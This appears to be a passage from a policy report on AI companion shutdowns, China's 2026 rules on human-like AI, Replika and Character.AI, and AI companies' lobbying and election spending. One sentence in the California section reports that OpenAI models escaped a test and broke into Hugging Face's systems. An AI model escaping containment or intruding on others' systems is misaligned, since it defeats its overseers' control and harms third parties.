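Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, had already made that promise for its own models. In November 2025, according to 量子位, it committed to keeping, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly or used widely in-house. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences about future models. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. Opus 3's responses in the interview had included a wish to keep writing, and Anthropic later gave it a blog. According to the #keep4o case file, Anthropic also postponed retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 after users objected.

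These commitments address both the possible welfare of the models and the feelings of users. Anthropic has promised to store old models, but not to let people talk to every one of them, so a user could still lose a companion whose weights are preserved. Opus 3 shows that a company can retire a model from its main lineup without cutting off everyone who is fond of it. That gives the #keep4o protesters a useful precedent, although OpenAI would have to weigh it against the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

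OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's proposals by October 2026, according to 量子位, though #keep4o was trending on X again that month. Some users had kept using a version of GPT-4o through the API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. The company scheduled the original May 2024 version for removal from the API on October 23. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API entirely on January 14, 2027.

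ChatGPT users are also protesting OpenAI's plan to withdraw an older voice mode on December 11. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep the old mode alongside the new one, emphasizing work, education and accessibility.

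## What did users do when regulators restricted AI companions?

OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, so its users had only the company to blame. In China, new national rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, and several of the country's largest technology companies responded by shutting down the features that let people create their own AI companions. Users complained, deleted apps and tried to organize, but the companies did not ask them to press officials to change the rules.

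### What the Chinese rules prohibit

The rules do not forbid adults from having AI boyfriends, but some headlines made the rules sound like a total ban. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026), an Associated Press report, carried a headline about Beijing deleting people's AI boyfriends overnight.

Five Chinese government bodies issued the rules on April 10: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the main internet regulator), the state planning commission, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator. The rules cover services offered to the public in China that provide sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style. A complete Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research as exempt if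 they involve no such interaction.

Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. The Japanese translation presents this as a single offense, but Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, so inducing dependence alone would violate the article. This stricter reading would put many more companions at risk, because almost any companion that people enjoy could make somebody dependent on it. Article 10 also bars providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users psychologically or get them addicted. Because this rule concerns the service's purpose, a companion isn't automatically illegal if one user prefers it to friends.

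The rules are much firmer about minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. Providers must give users of every age a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, a clear statement that they are talking to an AI, and an easy way to leave the conversation.

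Regulators encourage some companions, including ones for older people. The rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can order a provider to stop the service. Any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must complete a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator. App stores must check the filing.

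### What the companies did

Tencent moved first, removing the companion feature from its Yuanbao chatbot on June 30. On the evening of July 3, ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, that its "agents" would go offline on July 15. These were chatbots made by the company or by users, and each could have its own name, personality and voice. Alibaba sent a similar notice to users of its Qwen chatbot the next morning. Alibaba disabled human-like and user-created agents on July 10 and the rest on July 15, and users lost their settings and old conversations at shutdown, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026).

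Doubao's users could still read their old conversations until October 15. ByteDance directed them to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, but accounts differ on what they could take with them. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a three-month period for moving characters across, while The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that users had to build new ones from scratch. These accounts may differ less than they seem to. *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, explains that users could transfer some data but not the memory of past conversations, so a character could keep its name and description but have no record of its user.

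Saving the conversations was laborious too. ByteDance suggested screenshots or exported text, but one user would have had to scroll through tens of thousands of messages and select each one. Article 16 of the new rules requires providers to let users copy their chat histories, contrary to The Next Web's claim that the rules give users no right to take their data with them. Users could have cited this requirement against the companies, although it took effect five days after Alibaba disabled Qwen's human-like agents.

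Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba blamed the government in its notice. ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments," and Alibaba attributed the July 10 shutdown to upgrades and maintenance, as 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reported. Users had to infer the government connection from the date, whereas Uber had put the mayor's name on a button in its app.

In an article carried by 虎嗅网, a ByteDance employee said that the rules were the direct cause of the company pulling its agents and that the risk was too great. Doubao had so many user-made agents, for so many purposes, that the company could not review them all as the rules required. Some users had coaxed language-tutor agents into romantic relationships, so removing only the agents labeled as companions would not have solved the problem. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported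 that Alibaba was taking its agents down until it could work out how to comply.

MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, by contrast said it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business, and many smaller apps stayed open. ByteDance and Alibaba offered companions as one feature of a general-purpose assistant, so a serious violation could have endangered the whole product. Companions also cost more to run once they could handle voice and images, and many of their users paid nothing. ByteDance could keep some companion users and move the legal risk out of its main app by closing the feature and sending people to Maoxiang.

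It is unclear how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, but most people use a chatbot for other things, and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published a count of companion users. In 2024, when Doubao had only 26 million monthly users, ByteDance said the app had more than 8 million agents, but some users had made several, and many agents were tutors or tools. Maoxiang, which nearly everyone uses for its characters, had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, roughly 1% of Doubao's total. Doubao could have had well over 3.9 million users attached to a companion, because its agents were free and came with an app people already had.

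### How users responded

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had spent more than five hours a day talking to a Doubao agent based on Scaramouche, a video game character. She told Sixth Tone that the agent had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She could understand the regulatory and business reasons for the closure, but she thought ByteDance had disregarded users' rights by doing it so abruptly. "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship," she said.

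Many others also blamed the companies. In *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, 吕 (2026) reported complaints that the platforms had imposed a blanket shutdown when they could have charged for access or checked users' identities to keep children out. Some pointed out that ByteDance still let people create human-like agents in its other products. These users wanted the companies to comply more narrowly, which the rules seemed to allow, so they had no need to attack the rules.

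Other users blamed the government. According to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), some started a social media campaign urging people to call the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend, said it was as if their parents had forced them to separate. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu who was not especially attached to a chatbot, suspected that officials wanted women to give up virtual partners and have children. Many Chinese people shared that suspicion, but no such aim appears in the rules, and the experts ABC News interviewed gave other reasons for them, including suicides in the United States by young people who had used AI companions.

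Nobody has published a count of the calls, so the campaign could have involved dozens of people or many thousands. Some users also deleted the apps in protest. Others uploaded their old conversations to rival services and tried to recreate their companions there. Several of those services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). The protest may have been weaker because unhappy users could switch to these services.

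A user surnamed Chen had based her agent on an ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. After the shutdown, she joined a rights-protection group, where Chinese consumers coordinate complaints. She also moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same. Although she wanted the agent back, she described her use as an addiction that had kept her from getting over the relationship. The smokers whom tobacco companies tried to organize had similarly mixed feelings about cigarettes.

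The public was divided over the loss. Just Security reported that some parents were relieved because they had worried about how much their young children used AI companions.

The users who called and complained did not get their companions back. By early November, Doubao's October 15 deadline had passed, and no change in the rules or reversal by ByteDance or Alibaba had become public. *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily on November 5, still presented the measures as a balance between social benefits and overreliance. Officials might have changed how they enforced the rules without announcing it, especially since the detailed standards for supervising different kinds of service had not appeared when the companies announced the closures.

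### Replika and the Italian regulator

Replika's users had more success in 2023. In early February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the lack of effective age checks. Around the same time, users worldwide found that their companions would no longer take part in erotic role-play, which Luka had advertised.

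The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic content elsewhere. The timing suggests that regulatory pressure contributed to the removal, but doesn't show how much. A user in Texas whose companion had suddenly turned cold would naturally have blamed Luka.

Most of the anger went to Luka. Users accused the company of selling them an intimate relationship and then taking it away, and many demanded refunds. Some described their companions as lobotomized. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old one and value the new one less.

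Luka did not campaign against the Italian authority. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, presented the new filters as a safety measure and told Reuters that the company had never promised adult content, so users argued with Luka about what it had sold them. Luka also had little to gain from directing users' complaints to the authority, because the authority is independent of elected politicians and most of Replika's users could not vote in Italy.

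In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. Kuyda acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt them and said the company could only make up for it by giving them their partners back. Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers, according to Reuters. Luka depended on them far more than OpenAI depended on the people who chose GPT-4o, which gave Replika's users leverage that the #keep4o protesters lacked in 2026. They won this concession from the company, but the Italian authority continued its case and fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

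### Character.AI and its teenage users

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, an American service that lets people talk to millions of user-made characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

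Several families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides or other serious harm. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and the day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. No law yet required the company to end these chats, but it decided to do so under pressure from several sources. Teenagers therefore had no single official or rule to oppose.

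Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators and the press in its announcement, but it did not ask teenagers to complain to either. It apologized to its teenage users for removing a key feature and said it believed this was the right thing to do. The company had said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it could end their chats and keep most of its audience.

Some teenagers mourned the characters or were furious about losing them. On Reddit, others called themselves addicted and hoped the ban would help them stop, and a few were angry and relieved at once. There is less evidence about whom they blamed than there is for Replika's users. A year earlier, when Character.AI tightened its filters after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, many users blamed the company. VentureBeat reported complaints that the characters had become soulless and suggestions that the company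 build a separate product for children.

Character.AI would have struggled to use its teenage users as lobbyists even if it had wanted to. They could not vote, and the most immediate threat came from courts, which do not decide cases by how many messages the public sends. Desperate appeals from large numbers of 15-year-olds would also have supported the families' claim that the product made children dependent. TikTok had a similar problem when its users called Congress.

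### How far China's politics explains the companies' silence

Chinese companies had much stronger reasons than Luka or Character.AI to avoid a public fight. Chinese officials do not face competitive elections, so they have less to fear from users' votes. They also have many ways to punish a company that turns its users against a national policy, and the new rules let them summon its legal representative, inspect it and suspend its services. The companies had recently seen regulators use such powers. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. On June 26, 2026, a week before Doubao's notice, the same regulator announced that a campaign against AI abuses had removed more than 14,000 agents.

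Companies could still try to influence the rules less publicly. The Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft in December and accepted comments by email and post until January 25. The draft applied to any service that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. The final version covers only sustained emotional interaction and expressly exempts tools such as customer service bots, a valuable change for companies with general-purpose assistants. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that some companies had warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, but it isn't known whose comments led to the narrower scope. Attached users could comment too, though most would not have known in January that their companions were at risk.

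Chinese officials may also see users' distress as a sign that they need protection. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft with laws in New York and California. It argues that the American approach lets adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes mainly to prevent extreme harm, such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and judges artificial intimacy by its effect on their other relationships and on social values. An official who takes the Chinese view could hear that a woman cried for days over a chatbot and conclude that the rules had come too late.

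This reaction isn't unique to China, since some American critics of GPT-4o also saw its users' devotion as a sign that the model was unsafe. Luka and Character.AI didn't rally their users either, although both could criticize regulators far more freely than ByteDance could. China's political system probably explains why ByteDance and Alibaba didn't mention the rules in their notices, and why a campaign to call the authorities was unlikely to attract a corporate sponsor. It is less necessary to explain why the two companies complied, since they could give up companions without endangering their main products.

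The American cases are a limited comparison because Luka faced a foreign regulator and Character.AI was dealing with the deaths of children. Neither company faced a rule in its home country that would have ended its main business with adults. A company facing such a rule would have more to lose by giving in, and its users could vote there.

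## How have AI companies sought public support in fights over regulation?

As of early December 2026, no AI company is widely known to have used its chatbot to ask users to lobby officials. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all tried to influence AI legislation, but none is known to have shown users a message like Uber's pop-up in Colorado or TikTok's notification about Congress. A campaign aimed at most of ChatGPT's American users would have been hard to miss, but reporters may not have seen smaller appeals, such as a message to users in a single state or an email to a few thousand people.

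Citizens start many of the petitions about AI rules, sometimes to ask for more regulation. One example is *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, an open letter on Resistbot, a service that passes messages to American officials. The letter appeared in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, and had 233 signatures.

AI companies may also have had little reason to call on their users, because much of their lobbying has concerned who should regulate them. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. A New Yorker could imagine waiting 25 minutes for a car, but few ChatGPT users could say what would change for them if Congress overrode a state law. The companies have instead spent money on elections, sponsored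 a ballot measure and lobbied legislators.

### Experienced campaigners at OpenAI

OpenAI employs people who know how to run a user campaign. Chris Lehane, who built up Airbnb's host clubs, joined the company in 2024 and is now its chief global affairs officer. He also ran its communications for most of 2026, until OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). Hazelbaker had been at Uber for 11 years, during which the company lost the fight over New York's 2018 cap and won the campaign for Proposition 22. OpenAI said she would start in early December and work on public trust in AI.

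These appointments don't show that OpenAI plans to mobilize its users, since any large company wants experienced people in such jobs. Lehane's most prominent recent appeal was to politicians. On the eve of the November midterm elections, Politico published his memo "2028: The AI Election," which sets out five questions for presidential candidates on safety, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported that Lehane compared supporting a moratorium on data centers to voting for the Iraq war in 2002. Lehane wants candidates to take a path between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving it in the hands of a small elite. He cites polling to argue that voters would reward a candidate who leads on AI.

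### Two networks of super PACs

The largest public effort by people in the AI industry has been election spending through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with different goals.

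Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. In late 2025, its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national rules.

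Public First wants stronger safeguards, and much of its support comes from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars, including a $20 million donation, to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its support for regulation may be partly commercial, but the two networks were working against each other.

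Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over a New York congressional primary in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it wanted to punish, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and favored safety rules.

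Both networks were more cautious after that. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge analyzed their spending a week before the general election and found that only 5% of it had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

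Its largest spending on a competitive race went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts about $4.1 million in AI money, including her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In North Carolina, Leading the Future had supported Laurie Buckhout in her Republican primary, and she also lost in November.

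Public First called the results a crushing blow to efforts against AI regulation, but it also had losses. It spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favor his party. In Colorado, however, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans supported by either network were likely to do badly whatever voters thought of AI.

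There is better evidence that AI itself was a problem for candidates. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The spending also did little to build public support for the industry's policies. Super PACs mostly try to change which candidate people vote for, and an attack ad gives voters no reason to contact an official about a bill. The ads can still influence legislators who fear being targeted next, but that fear depends on the super PAC having a record of ending political careers, and Leading the Future did not establish one in November.

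### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future is modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won.

Fairshake said afterward that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Spending small sums on likely winners may help a group gain friends in Congress, but it also inflates the group's success rate.

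Crypto companies also have a lasting organization of users, which AI companies have not copied. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, launched the group, Stand With Crypto, in 2023. People sign up online and receive messages about bills that affect crypto, with forms for contacting their representatives. The group also grades politicians on their attitude to crypto and endorses candidates. It claims more than two million members, though joining takes little effort.

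Stand With Crypto stays in touch with its members between votes, as Airbnb's host clubs did. Its members also have money at stake, because they own assets that could lose value under hostile rules. But it asks most of them for very little, so it can be much larger than the clubs.

Its influence on elections is hard to judge. It endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and according to White, 32 of them had at least a 75% chance of winning, including 27 with at least a 90% chance. Most would have won without its help. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But legislators had just seen Fairshake spend heavily against the industry's critics. Coinbase has funded both groups, and nobody has separated the effect of the members from that of Fairshake's spending.

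Lehane knows this model from Coinbase, whose board he joined in 2024, but no AI company is known to have created an equivalent group for chatbot users. The closest thing to a citizens' group in the midterms was the Guardrails Alliance, on the opposing side, which describes itself as workers and activists seeking stronger AI rules. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina.

An AI company that wanted to copy Stand With Crypto would have to decide what interest its members shared. Crypto owners all benefit when prices rise, but people who use ChatGPT to write emails, and who may worry that it will take their jobs, have no similar interest in common. Users who are attached to a chatbot do, but they are a small part of a general-purpose chatbot's audience, and the #keep4o protesters organized themselves against OpenAI.

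### OpenAI's ballot initiative in California

OpenAI came closest to seeking direct public support for a policy in California, where companies can put proposed laws to voters. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

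Common Sense Media then planned to put stricter rules on the ballot, and OpenAI prepared a rival measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under a clause in each measure, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. Voters who supported protecting children in general could therefore have defeated the stricter rules by giving the milder ones more votes.

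OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined measure, which included age checks, limits on emotionally manipulative chatbots, independent safety audits and enforcement by the state attorney general. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI had sought the deal because it feared a stricter ban.

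The merger didn't satisfy other child safety groups. In March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) objected that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules for its own product. Common Sense Media's authorship partly answers the last objection, but OpenAI still negotiated over the text.

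Critics also objected to using a ballot measure at all. LAist reported that if voters approved it, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it. One critic thought OpenAI wanted a deal because this threshold would make it hard for lawmakers to add protections as the technology changed. Uber and its allies had used the same advantage in Proposition 22, which required a seven-eighths vote to amend. A company that wins such a vote doesn't need to rally its supporters again the following year, as it might after defeating a bill.

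OpenAI could have promoted the measure in ChatGPT, as Uber promoted Proposition 22 in its app, but there is no known evidence that it did. California's new rules came from the legislature instead. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed bills in September that included limits on chatbot sessions.

By then OpenAI was negotiating more openly. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a change in how the company negotiated over one of the new laws, named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had earlier opposed. It did so after its own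 models escaped a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI would have found it very hard to ask users to help fight safety rules.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 bills about chatbots in 34 states in early 2026. Six of them, in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but had similar changes that favored companies. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover some of Google's and Meta's products. The bills also restricted lawsuits by users, and most narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a child.

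Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated them, but doesn't establish that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was consistent about what it wanted. His group objected that Hawaii's provisions on minors might force companies to check users' ages.

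A spokeswoman for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the industry of supplying bills and then using proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. That would be astroturfing, but the article identifies no such group behind these six bills. It documents ordinary lobbying, which Google could do without involving its users. Wen and colleagues' findings on Uber suggest why a company might prefer to leave users out, since few customers would support these exemptions.

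### Boycotts and support for Claude

Some chatbot users have taken sides in political disputes without a company asking them to. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to a $25 million donation by Brockman and his wife to a super PAC supporting President Trump, and to the immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

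The boycott grew much larger at the end of February because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

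Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the next day. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT nearly four times as often that day as the day before. QuitGPT eventually claimed more than a million participants, but its count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign. A one-day jump in deletions is also weak evidence of how many people stayed away. OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its agreement a few days later, though it was under pressure from employees and the press as well as users.

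The public rallied to Anthropic in its fight with the government, which is rare for an AI company. Its new supporters agreed with the company about surveillance and weapons. Many had been using a competitor's chatbot until that week, so attachment to Claude can't explain their reaction. Anthropic made it easier for newcomers to import information from other chatbots, but it is not known to have asked them to contact officials. It challenged the government in court, where its app store ranking made no difference.

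Culpepper and Thelen expected platforms to lose influence when people thought as citizens instead of consumers. QuitGPT fits that prediction, since Brockman's political donation gave ChatGPT's customers a reason to leave. But Anthropic gained customers because people were thinking as citizens, which the theory explains less well. A company that defends a limit the public wants may be able to appeal to people's political values as well as their dependence on its product.

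### Bradley Tusk's warning

Bradley Tusk, who organized Uber's 2015 campaign in New York, thinks AI companies are in a much weaker position than Uber was. In his 2026 Tusk Ventures essay, *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, he argues that politicians respond only to what affects their next election, and that "when voters hate something this much, politicians hate it too." Writing months before the midterms, he predicted that donations and attack ads would be far from enough to stop regulation. Tusk invests in startups and has long sold political advice, so he benefits if founders worry about regulation.

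His evidence includes a University of Pennsylvania survey from March 2026 in which 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect and 42% a negative one. Other polls have found similar views. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

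Lehane's own polling shows similar results, although he uses it to make a more optimistic case. He reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development, but this includes 53% who want stronger safeguards and only 13% who support it without them. Another 24% favor a pause, so 77% of voters want either stronger safeguards or a pause, close to Gallup's 80%.

These polls asked about AI in general, not about losing a particular chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can also want stricter rules for OpenAI, as many riders did for Uber. The polls are therefore a good guide to how the general public would respond to a campaign against safety rules, but not to how attached users would react if a rule took their companion away.

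Tusk advises companies to study the politicians involved and to propose regulations that their own products already meet, ideally ones that competitors don't. OpenAI's first ballot measure, which mostly restated existing law, would have fit his advice to propose rules a company already meets. Although Tusk helped turn Uber's riders into a political force, he does not suggest in his essay that AI companies mobilize their users.

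## Which AI rules could attached users be rallied against?

In 2026 surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots for company or personal matters ranged from 4% to 27%, mainly because the surveys counted different things. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults. About half used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who sought emotional support was about twice the average for all adults.

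The high figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users in May and found 1,000 who qualified as "companion users," for a margin of error of 3.68 points (Shimabukuro, 2026). But people qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves, which 66% of the companion users had done. Only 20% of them had turned to AI when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

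Other surveys vary just as much. In Verasight's survey of 1,000 adults, *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% had tried a companion app and 8% used one frequently. Many respondents were probably counting general assistants like ChatGPT, since only 3% of Pew's respondents used Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for one of these in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

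Someone can use a chatbot for company without being attached to it. The Elon survey comes closest to measuring attachment, because it asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these users, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit, and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot are about 6.5% of adult internet users.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a much smaller number: an estimated 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for a more worrying pattern, such as attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method can alter the estimate considerably.

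### A few hundred people per congressional district

GPT-4o is the best test case for how many voters a company could hope to mobilize in defense of a single model, because OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose it each day in January 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gives more than 900 million weekly users for early 2026, and 0.1% of that is 900,000 people.

According to the website Airefs, the United States accounted for 18% of ChatGPT's visitors in October 2026. If the same share held in January, and American ChatGPT users were as likely as others to use GPT-4o, then 162,000 GPT-4o users were American. Spread evenly over 435 congressional districts, that is about 372 per district, or roughly one resident in 2,000.

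This estimate is meant as an upper bound on the number of people who were both loyal to GPT-4o and still using it. It counts everyone who chose the model as loyal, although some only needed it for work, and assumes they were all adults who could vote. It also applies a daily percentage to the larger number of weekly users. However, it leaves out free users who missed GPT-4o.

The American share may also be too high. Eighteen percent of 900 million users is 162 million people, but 44% of Pew's respondents used ChatGPT, which works out to only about 120 million adults. That number would mean about 275 GPT-4o users per district. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports that only the United States had more users than India, so the United States must have had over 100 million. The lowest plausible figure is therefore about 230 per district.

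Most attached users would never contact an official. The main petition to save GPT-4o collected nearly 24,000 signatures worldwide. If 18% of the signers were American, there would be about ten in each congressional district. Congressional offices that receive more than a thousand contacts a week would hardly notice ten more.

A state legislator might notice a small group, however. Three emails per legislator were enough to change votes in Bergan's New Hampshire experiment. A small group can also fill the witness list at a committee hearing, and its members may remember the vote at the next election after others have forgotten it. Such pressure works best when nobody on the other side cares as much, but in fights over companion chatbots, the other side includes parents who believe a chatbot contributed to their child's death.

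A company could potentially rally far more people against a rule that threatens all personal conversation with AI. Around 17 million people, or 6.5% of adult internet users, would miss such conversation a lot, which is nearly 40,000 per district. Most of them could presumably get over losing one model if they could still talk to another. The number of people a company could rally therefore depends mainly on what a rule takes away.

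### What users have lost so far

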